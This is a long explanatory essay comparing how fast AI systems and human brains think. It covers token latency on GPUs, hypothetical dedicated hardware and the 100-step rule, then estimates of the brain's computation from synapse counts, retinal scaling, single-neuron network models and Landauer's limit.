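200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

In those 20 milliseconds the clock ticks 28 million times, while a neuron at 100 spikes per second fires twice. A token isn't equivalent to a spike, so this comparison doesn't measure which thinks faster, but it shows that clock speed is a poor guide to how long a result takes.

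The numbers apply to one chip and to how people ran models on it at the start of 2024. The method also works for other chips and setups, because the time per token is always the number of sequential multiplications times the duration of each. If all 200 multiplications took the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the model would produce about 1,100 tokens per second. The chip's total output would fall, because such short multiplications leave most of its arithmetic units idle. One commenter on the post expected processors like those from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, to cut the delay drastically.

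The same calculation can be applied to a model running at 10,000 times human speed. A fast typist writes two words per second, so the model would have to write 20,000. A reply under Erdil's post equates 50 tokens per second with roughly 20 words per second, which makes the target about 50,000 tokens per second. That leaves a tenth of a microsecond for each of the 200 multiplications, and the A100 needs at least 45 times as long for each one.

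Erdil preferred to compare throughput. He estimated that one token takes 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This is less persuasive than his latency calculation, because a brain's capacity comes from a vast number of slow parts working at once, and each token has to wait for the tokens before it. People can't use all that capacity on one sentence, and they speak far more slowly than 1,000 words per second.

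One reader used the latency figure to argue against Erdil. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, easily 100 times a programmer's output. Erdil answered that he thought AI could be faster than people, but not by the factor of ten million that comes from dividing a gigahertz clock rate by a neuron's 100 spikes per second. He also objected to comparing speed without considering quality. GPT-4 took longer than GPT-3.5 to generate each token, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task that needed real thought.

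The same argument also covered whether machines are always much faster than people once they can do a task at all. Computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but they write text about 20 times faster, according to the discussion under the post. The discussion also included a case where machines were slower. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong at chess as the world champion Garry Kasparov, but programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only with orders of magnitude more time to think. A machine that relies on searching through many possibilities can match people at a task while taking far longer.

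### Hardware built for speed

The most direct reply to Erdil is that he timed GPUs, the wrong hardware to compare with a brain. GPUs share a limited number of arithmetic units among all the connections in a network, because that is the cheapest way to serve many users. In a brain, every connection has its own synapse. An engineer who works on AI chips argued in the comments that a silicon chip could likewise give every connection its own circuit.

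His calculation starts from the H100, the successor to the A100. He used its advertised performance and a clock speed of 1.755 GHz to calculate that it has about 564,000 units that can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so giving each weight its own unit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. He estimated that such a machine would be one to two million times faster than the brain if the brain's "clock" runs at one or two kilohertz.

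Another reader objected that the speed of light limits the clock. A single chip with 10^15 such units would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes about three microseconds to cross one kilometre. A clock that has to reach the whole chip could therefore run at only around 300 kHz. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of smaller chips could pass results along optical fibres, with a group of chips handling each layer. Each chip could then keep a fast clock, though each layer would still have to wait for the signal from the layer before.

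He then did a more careful calculation, which weakens his headline figure. He allowed a person 187 milliseconds of pure neural processing between seeing something and moving a limb, which is enough time for 187 layers at one kilohertz. He allowed the machine ten clock cycles per layer, and found it would need a 10 GHz clock to be a million times faster. At the H100's actual clock speed, the same 187 layers would take about one microsecond, making the machine about 175,000 times faster. That is still well above 10,000, but nobody has built such a machine. He thought nobody would want to, because slower systems that share hardware earn more from the same silicon, and models at the time tended to go wrong within minutes anyway. He added that physical work would limit the pace of research long before the speed-up reached a million.

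Total computing capacity is a smaller obstacle than coordination between chips. If one H100 matches the brain's estimated FLOP/s, as Erdil assumed, then running a brain's worth of computation 10,000 times faster would take 10,000 H100s, and AI companies own larger clusters than that. But they can't easily make 10,000 chips work on one train of thought without the chips spending most of their time waiting for data from one another.

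Another defender of the ratio compared how much power chips and brains use per unit of volume. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the active part is a millimetre thick. A brain using 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres gives off 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, which is 100,000 times less. He argued that chips have nearly reached the physical limits on clock speed and heat, whereas evolution left the brain far below them. Anyone who ran the brain's important computations in silicon could therefore run them at much higher power, and engineers usually turn extra power into speed. He later gave 10,000 as a reasonable rough figure.

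Power density doesn't independently confirm the book's number, because the amount of computation a watt supports depends on the energy each operation uses. On Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts to do the arithmetic the brain is estimated to do with 20, which is 35 times as much power. Dividing the 100,000-fold difference in power density by 35 leaves a ratio of about 3,000 in computation per unit of volume. Engineers could use that extra computation to do more things at once as easily as to do one thing faster. The argument makes a large speed advantage plausible, but its result could be off by a factor of ten or more.

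The dispute resumed in 2025, after the book appeared. Some readers called its comparison an egregious error or simply false. Another reader saw nothing wrong with it and asked them online to explain. He granted that a synapse might be much more complicated than a number in a computer, which would increase the total computation, but he didn't see why that should lower the maximum speed if the extra work could be done in parallel. He also pointed out that even fast nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, while signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light.

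One objector, who had rejected the transistor argument while agreeing that AI could run faster than people, changed his mind. He said that he had been confused and called the book's argument "directionally correct". Someone else thought he had given in too soon, because 1,000 transistor operations seemed far too few for a spike and billions might be closer. The reply was that this confused the number of transistors with the number of steps. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors, but they work in parallel, so a multiplication takes only around eight clock cycles. A hundred multiplications in a row would fit within the 1,000 operations the book allows.

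This reading makes the book's argument more defensible, but the critic replied that if the 1,000 counts only steps in sequence, the claim is about a possibly enormous cluster of machines, and the tempting picture of one transistor standing in for one neuron no longer applies. The two sides ended up close together, agreeing that silicon could step through a brain-like computation much faster than a brain does, but that current chips running current models are not nearly 10,000 times faster.

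### Why fast steps are worth more than extra parts

Speed in sequence is valuable because a fast serial machine can stand in for many slow parallel ones, but generally not the reverse.

The fast machine imitates the slow units by storing every unit's current state in a list, working out each unit's next state in turn, and replacing the old states with the new ones once it has worked them all out. This requires memory to hold the list and time to read from it.

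Extra workers can't replace speed so easily. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of what faster minds and larger groups can each achieve, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one.

Computer scientists describe the limit with two numbers, the total number of steps W and the length D of the longest chain in which each step depends on the last. With p processors that each perform r steps per second, the time T satisfies:

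T ≥ W ÷ (p × r) and T ≥ D ÷ r

Adding processors reduces only the first of these limits. Yudkowsky imagines running a spreadsheet on a machine with a billion processors, each running at 100 cycles per second. If a task has a billion steps and its longest chain is ten steps, this machine could finish in a tenth of a second, while a single 1 GHz processor would need one second. If the longest chain is ten million steps, the single processor still needs one second, but the billion slow ones need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

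The word "generally" is needed because some chains of dependent steps can be shortened. Calculating a column of 10,000 running totals in order takes about 10,000 steps, since each total depends on the one above. A parallel machine can do it in around 14 rounds by adding neighbouring entries in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Parallelism can't replace serial speed in calculations that have no such shortcut.

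A fast machine can also have too few parts to match the brain. A single arithmetic unit doing one operation per nanosecond would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to do the 10^15 operations that the brain is supposed to perform in one second. A clock ten million times faster than a neuron doesn't make up for having one arithmetic unit against 10^14 synapses. To think quickly, a machine needs both fast steps and enough hardware to do all the work of each step at once.

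### The 100-step rule

Slow neurons limit how the brain can work. People recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so there is time for only about 100 responses in a row. Researchers call this the 100-step rule, which goes back to the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* describes the rule as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour, and reports that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. Since a neuron can pass only a few bits to the next one in each step, much of the brain's knowledge has to lie in its pattern of connections.

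If a brain recognises a face in 100 steps and each step takes 1,000 clock cycles to imitate, a 1 GHz machine with enough circuits needs 100,000 cycles, or a tenth of a millisecond. A person takes 300 milliseconds, so the machine would be 3,000 times faster. This estimate is better evidence than the firing rate alone because it starts from how long people take to do something, but it still depends on the book's figure of 1,000 cycles.

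Erdil's language model has a similar depth, with 200 matrix multiplications in a row. If one multiplication, which updates a whole layer, roughly corresponds to one step in the brain, then the A100 took 100 microseconds per step and neurons take about three milliseconds, making the A100 about 30 times faster. At its minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, it would have been nearly 700 times faster. The correspondence is loose, but comparing one step in each network is closer to like for like than comparing a clock tick with a spike.

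The rule covers only quick perception and reaction. A person who thinks about a proof for an hour has time for over a million three-millisecond steps, and nobody knows how many the proof needs. The same uncertainty applies to language models, which work through hard problems by producing long runs of tokens, each of which passes through all the layers. The 10,000-times calculation covers only the speed of each step, but how long a thought takes also depends on the number of steps.

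### Ten bits per second

If the speed of thought depended simply on neuron speed, measuring one should give a rough idea of the other. Zheng and Meister tried to measure the speed of human behaviour in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

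Other activities gave similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible scrambles, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and someone who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some entries in Zheng and Meister's table are well above it. The table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. The speech rate holds across 17 languages because, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains, faster languages carry fewer bits per syllable. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports a typical range of about 5 to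 20 bits per second.

What counts as information depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a person's information rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome they remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks this leaves out too much. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, have argued in print that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But he found the case for a very low rate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for comparing thinking speeds.

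A spike carries about two bits, so a neuron in the cortex, firing a few times per second, transmits around 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour. If all 100 billion neurons transmitted at that rate, the brain's internal traffic would be around 10^12 bits per second, a hundred billion times the rate for behaviour. Zheng and Meister found a similar gap in flies. From published measurements of a tethered fly turning in response to a moving scene, they calculated that its turns carried less than one bit per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of scene.

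Zheng and Meister can't fully explain this gap. Part of it arises because the brain does its early sensory processing in parallel but thinks about one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering many at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suspect that thinking works this way because it evolved from a nervous system that steered a body, which can only be in one place at a time. Whatever the reason, the speed of human thought depends on how the brain organises its neurons, and nobody could have derived it from their firing rate.

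The argument that AI will think faster because its parts switch faster needs a link between the speed of the parts and the speed of the whole, and in the brain that link is not understood. Another version of the transistor argument is much less vulnerable to this problem. If a machine copied the brain's whole organisation, including its bottlenecks, and ran every step 10,000 times faster, its behaviour would also speed up 10,000 times, from about 10 bits per second to about 100,000. We could be confident of that without explaining why the brain's figure is 10 bits.

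Current AI isn't such a copy, so its speed has to be measured directly. Erdil's model produced 20 words per second, or about 100 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. That is ten times the typist's rate, but the comparison holds only if the model's text is as good as the typist's. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at kilobits per second, and to excel at any human task "simply because" computing power doubles every two years. Their second expectation relies on hardware being sufficient, an inference Yudkowsky rejected when Moravec made it.

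### Whether a speed ratio can survive Yudkowsky's own objection

Yudkowsky dismisses forecasts that use estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AI will arrive, because a brain and an AI would use computation in completely different ways. A critic could make the same objection to comparing steps per second, since the time a neuron takes to spike doesn't show how fast an AI thinks if the AI doesn't think in spikes.

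His defence is strongest if the machine is an emulation, a computer that reproduces the brain's own steps. The ratio then compares the same process on two kinds of hardware, like running an old program on a new computer. This comparison doesn't depend on the builders knowing any other way to think. One possible AI would be that fast, which is enough to show that the human pace isn't a physical limit. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* presents the number mainly to make this point.

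The objection does apply if someone takes 10,000 as a forecast for the first human-level AI. Such a system might need far more steps per thought than a brain, as chess programs did in 1997, or far fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that computers tend to become much faster than people soon after people work out how to make them do the right computations, and they cite pocket calculators. Arithmetic is an especially favourable example, since computers had a much smaller lead over people in writing text.

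When the ratio is used to show what is possible, it resembles Karnofsky's use of biology to bound a forecast. Neither requires the first AI to work like a brain. Yudkowsky can consistently accept the ratio and reject Karnofsky's bound, because a brain's steps are known to produce a mind, while he doubts that the training methods in the bound ever would. But he can't object to bounds in general merely because they start from biology.

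Neither reading of the ratio can be used to predict a date, because the ratio doesn't measure what the builders know, how much computing power they need, or how many processors they can afford.

The book allows 1,000 operations per spike and 100 spikes per second, so a machine matches a neuron at 100,000 cycles per second. ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, sent out timing pulses at that rate, which gives a ratio of exactly one. It used vacuum tubes instead of transistors, but the formula applies to any switch. Engineers in 1945 could therefore already run operations at the speed needed for human thought under the formula, but they had only about 18,000 tubes and did not know which operations to perform.

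## Putting the brain's activity into computer operations

Forecasters have used two methods, which Carlsmith calls mechanistic and functional, to estimate how much computing power it would take to match a brain. The mechanistic method counts the signals inside the brain and assigns a number of operations to each. The functional method takes a part of the nervous system whose job a program can already do, and scales up the computing power the program uses to the size of the whole brain.

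### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

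Each spike uses energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At 1.8 spikes per second, cortical neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives this evidence the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

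The conversion factor is the number of operations per spike, and the lowest value in common use is one. A computer can imitate the arrival of a spike by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, so 8-bit numbers would probably be precise enough for this addition. Carlsmith allows 100 operations as a high value, which covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of 40 FLOP for the rise and fall of a spike's effect over 20 milliseconds and at least ten more for learning.

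| Inputs | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, lowest | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle values | 10^14 | 1 | 10 | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, highest | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 |

In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Kurzweil's 1999 figure comes from 100 trillion connections that each perform 200 calculations per second. That rate is close to the fastest a typical neuron can fire, so Kurzweil was counting what the connections could do if they all ran at full speed at once, which the brain's energy supply could never support. At one spike per second, his figure falls to 10^14 calculations per second. His 2005 upper bound, which he rounded to 10^19, adds 1,000 calculations per signal to cover interactions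 between inputs in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals.

The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At 1,000 updates per second and one operation per update, this requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, regardless of how often the neurons fire.

A simulation must also work out whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least 1,000 to one, but each receives at most one spike per second. If the simulation checks every neuron 1,000 times per second, it may therefore process about as many neuron updates as synapse updates. A simple neuron model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the flow of charged particles through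 a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he keeps his upper figure at 10^17.

He lists about ten earlier estimates that use some version of this multiplication, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17. Their overlap is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, and all of them are wrong if a spike is the wrong thing to count.

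### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided assigning a cost to each spike by comparing the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs. The retina contains about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on differences in brightness across one patch of the image, or changes over time, which reveal edges and movement. The retina as a whole processes about ten images per second. Moravec found that a program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives:

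1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the least secure. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimate changed. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. He changed to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure to 10^14. (Carlsmith attributes 10^14 to the 1988 book, but Moravec's own account gives 10^13.)

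Moravec's retinal calculation gave 10^9 both times. His later book puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by those counts would give only 10^12, so the 1988 figure must have been based on different counts or some further allowance. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, Moravec compares weights instead. The brain is 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, which again gives about 10^14. Neuron numbers, volume and weight are all stand-ins for the amount of computation, and choosing between them can change the answer by a factor of 100.

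Moravec's figure equals 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He says this is probably not enough to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Moravec also compared his estimate of the brain's processing power with its memory. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every million instructions per second. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history. Moravec found the match striking, but he explained that computers stay near this ratio because customers want machines that respond at a human pace. The match therefore does little to confirm his estimate.

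It is also unclear how well 100 instructions per detection represents what the retina does. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal output cells, and even the networks that need less computation use around 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. For a million cells that comes to 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina, and scaling by volume then gives 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. But far simpler models predict the same cells nearly as well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported one whose predictions correlated 80% with a cell's responses to a film. The cell's own responses to repeated showings correlated only 85 to 90% with each other, so a model that used more computation had little left to explain.

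Even an exact figure for the retina might not scale to the rest of the brain. Signals pass through the retina almost entirely in one direction, and nobody knows what most circuits deeper in the brain do. Kurzweil also estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain from a program that located sounds as the auditory system does, and 10^15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

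The best-known estimates overlap but measure different things. Moravec counted instructions in a program that does the brain's job. Kurzweil counted signals at their maximum rate and got 2 × 10^16. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task the brain can perform, given the right software and ample memory. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

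### Fitting a network to one neuron

The neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested the conversion factor by training artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. They published the work in 2021, and Carlsmith examined an earlier version.

They began with a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. The simulation divides the cell's dendrites into many compartments, each with its own voltage. They fed random spikes into the simulated cell's synapses and recorded its response. They then trained networks to predict, from the same inputs, the cell's voltage and when it would spike, to the millisecond.

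Many of the designs they tried fitted the data poorly. The one that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is a row of artificial units that look for the same pattern at different moments. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage and predicted the spikes accurately. Carlsmith estimated its cost from the size of its layers:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million

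other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The network performs roughly ten million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity. This requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. If each input receives one spike per second, the conversion factor is about 16 million FLOP per spike, compared with the 1 to 100 that Carlsmith allowed.

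Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the cell's voltage. When the team removed their effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Beniaguev's network imitated a simulated neuron, which may leave out things that matter in a living cell. Its inputs were random, and it had to predict exact spike times, although many of the brain's tasks may depend only on how often neurons fire. Beniaguev and his colleagues describe the network's size as an upper bound, since a smaller one might do as well. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Aaron Spieler and colleagues reported matching the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. If their model uses each number once per millisecond, it needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, around a thousand times less than Beniaguev's network. The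 whole-brain figure would then be close to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Other results also suggest a lower factor. In 2018, a team led by Balázs Ujfalussy predicted over 90% of the voltage changes in a model of a different pyramidal cell by adding up its inputs and applying a single curve to the total. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits the factor, because they mostly add up small groups of inputs and transform each sum, and a branching tree can't have more of these groups than it has inputs.

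Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. If each addition takes one FLOP and each transformation ten, adding all the inputs and transforming the total once takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs into ten branches, each with its own transformation, takes 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold. The increase may be larger if a simulation has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, because most inputs receive no spike in that time and so need no addition.

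Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted had a more general reason to expect a low factor. They doubted that a neuron could be doing much computation, because it takes in and sends out only a limited number of bits. But a calculation with a small input and a small output can still take a lot of computation. Finding the two prime factors of one number with only about 800 bits took the equivalent of one processor core working for 900 years, though neurons don't appear to be factorising numbers.

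Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a better test: teaching a real pyramidal cell to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron does a lot of useful computation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, another adviser, was very sceptical that it would work. The size of a network that predicts a neuron doesn't show how much useful computation the neuron does, because a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Hurricanes, for example, can be forecast with a supercomputer but couldn't be used to run its other programs.

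### Copying the parts or doing the job

Imitating a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing the machine's work. Carlsmith imagines someone who doesn't understand the V100, a GPU from 2017, and tries to estimate its computing power from the activity of its transistors. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

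Hobbyists have run into the same slowdown when simulating old processors. The 6502, used in many home computers of the 1970s and 1980s, originally ran at about a million cycles per second. A program that simulated every transistor in it ran at about a thousand cycles per second on a computer with a clock speed of around a billion cycles per second, so each simulated cycle took about a million cycles of the newer machine. A program that reproduced only the effect of each 6502 instruction would need far fewer, because it could add two numbers directly without working out the voltage on every wire.

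Brains offer some similar shortcuts. A locust neuron that helps the insect jump away from approaching objects appears to multiply and take logarithms using its membranes and dendrites. A computer can do these operations directly, without simulating the membranes. On a larger scale, recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If only those variables matter, simulating every synapse wastes computation.

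Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain rise with the amount of detail included. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a whole brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s with a model of groups of neurons and 10^43 FLOP/s with one that follows individual molecules, a difference of a factor of 10^28.

These examples don't prove that the low estimates are high enough. People can leave out the physics of a transistor because they know what the transistor is for. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doesn't think a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle. Until a simplified model works, its builders can't be sure they left out only unnecessary details.

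### Noise is cheap to add and expensive to remove

The conversion factor also depends on whether the computer is simulating the brain or the reverse. A synapse that receives a spike releases its chemical signal with a probability that can be below 10% or above 90%. A computer can simulate this in a few operations by drawing a random number and comparing it with the probability. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thinks the brain may control this randomness in more complicated ways, but Carlsmith's best guess is that simulating it adds little computation.

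Getting exact results from noisy parts is harder. Suppose an engineer wants to store a number as the strength of a connection, and each connection can reliably hold only 26 levels. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so the engineer needs about 2,500 times finer resolution. Averaging several noisy connections helps, but the error falls only with the square root of their number:

connections needed ≈ 2,500² ≈ 6 million

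Storing the number as separate binary digits takes far fewer units. If a noisy unit gives the wrong digit 10% of the time, and errors are independent, a majority vote among 23 units is wrong less than once in a million. Sixteen digits would take 368 units, plus the parts that count the votes, which are noisy too. Digital computers avoid most of this redundancy because each transistor only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one, and engineers leave a wide gap between the two.

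Because of these costs, Yudkowsky expects exact addition to need more synapses than transistors (*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). No single rate therefore converts between spikes and computer operations in both directions. A computer might replace a spike with one operation, but a brain would need a great many spikes to replace that operation. This difference partly explains the enormous gap between Moravec's two ratings of human computing ability.

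For AI forecasting, the easier direction of conversion is usually the relevant one, because the computer has to do the brain's work. This is a reason to expect the computer to need less computation than a count of spikes suggests. If the brain uses many neurons to hold one value steady, a precise machine can store the value once. But this saving applies only where the brain uses extra neurons to overcome noise, and nobody knows how much of its activity that is.

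### How close the brain is to the physical limit

Yudkowsky has another reason to think a computer could do the brain's work with fewer operations. He says the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows. This limit comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Jared Kaplan discusses in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). According to the principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

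Yudkowsky blames the brain's inefficiency on the pumping of charged particles that readies a neuron for its next spike. Evolution can do better given enough time. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes cells' fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and general intelligence is younger still, so Yudkowsky doubts that the brain's methods of thinking are anywhere near the best possible.

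Yudkowsky's figure of half a million depends on how much computation a spike does. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10^-13 joules on each, about 70 million times Landauer's minimum. If a computer would have to erase 1,000 bits to do the work of one spike, the brain is only 70,000 times above the minimum. Half a million corresponds to about 130 bits per spike. That figure is reasonable, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy. But it isn't independent evidence about the conversion factor, because calculating it requires assuming one.

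Defenders of the brain's efficiency, such as the AI writer Jacob Cannell, object to the comparison with Landauer's minimum. A brain has to carry signals over centimetres and keep them strong enough to stand out from random thermal motion, and any real computer also has to use energy for this. They think the brain should be compared with the best machine engineers could build for the same job, and that it does well by that test. An H100 uses 35 times as much power as the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. But this comparison also depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain does the equivalent of only 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 does nearly three times as much computation per watt.

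The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of efficiency, namely energy per operation and the number of operations per task. If neurons could restore their charge with half the energy, the brain would need less food but would send just as many spikes. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million therefore doesn't mean an AI could manage with half a million times fewer FLOP/s. It supports his conclusion only by analogy, as a sign that evolution leaves waste in brains. His arguments from precision and serial speed bear more directly on the number of operations.

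Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, using instructions that fit in a genome, and it could never redesign the whole thing from scratch. A designer without those restrictions might find methods that need far fewer operations. Christiano, however, expects that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, an estimate based on the brain would be close to the minimum number of operations needed. Carlsmith reports Christiano's claim but did not investigate it.

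Landauer's principle is more useful as an upper limit. A power supply of 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Sandberg got 1.6 × 10^22 by using a smaller energy per bit. The seven-layer network that imitated a neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, would perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Even if each FLOP erased only a few bits, a brain performing the same operations would have to run at about the physical limit. Neurons appear to be thousands of times less efficient than that, so the network is probably doing far more computation than the neuron. This isn't certain, because some physical processes use very little energy but take an enormous amount of computation to simulate.

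### One H100 and one brain

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts one H100 and one brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s each. If the estimate for the brain is right, one H100 can do enough arithmetic each second to perform the brain's tasks, provided that somebody has written or trained the right software and the chip can get its data in time.

The match is approximate, because the estimate for the brain is so uncertain:

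| Estimate for the brain, in operations per second | H100s needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, lowest) | 0.01 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 0.1 |
| 10^15 | 1 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 20 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, highest) | 100 |
| 2 × 10^21 (seven-layer network for every neuron) | 2 million |

A large company can easily buy the number of chips in every row except the last. A forecaster can therefore conclude that limits on arithmetic alone probably don't prevent a well-funded developer from running a human-level AI. This conclusion is more robust than the exact match, since it holds even if 10^15 is 100 times too low.

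One H100 has enough arithmetic for such a system, but it may not have enough memory. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, as Moravec assumed, the synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 chips. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the network's connections at every time step. An AI that didn't copy the brain's synapses might need much less memory, but then an estimate based on counting synapses would also be a weaker guide to how much arithmetic it needs.

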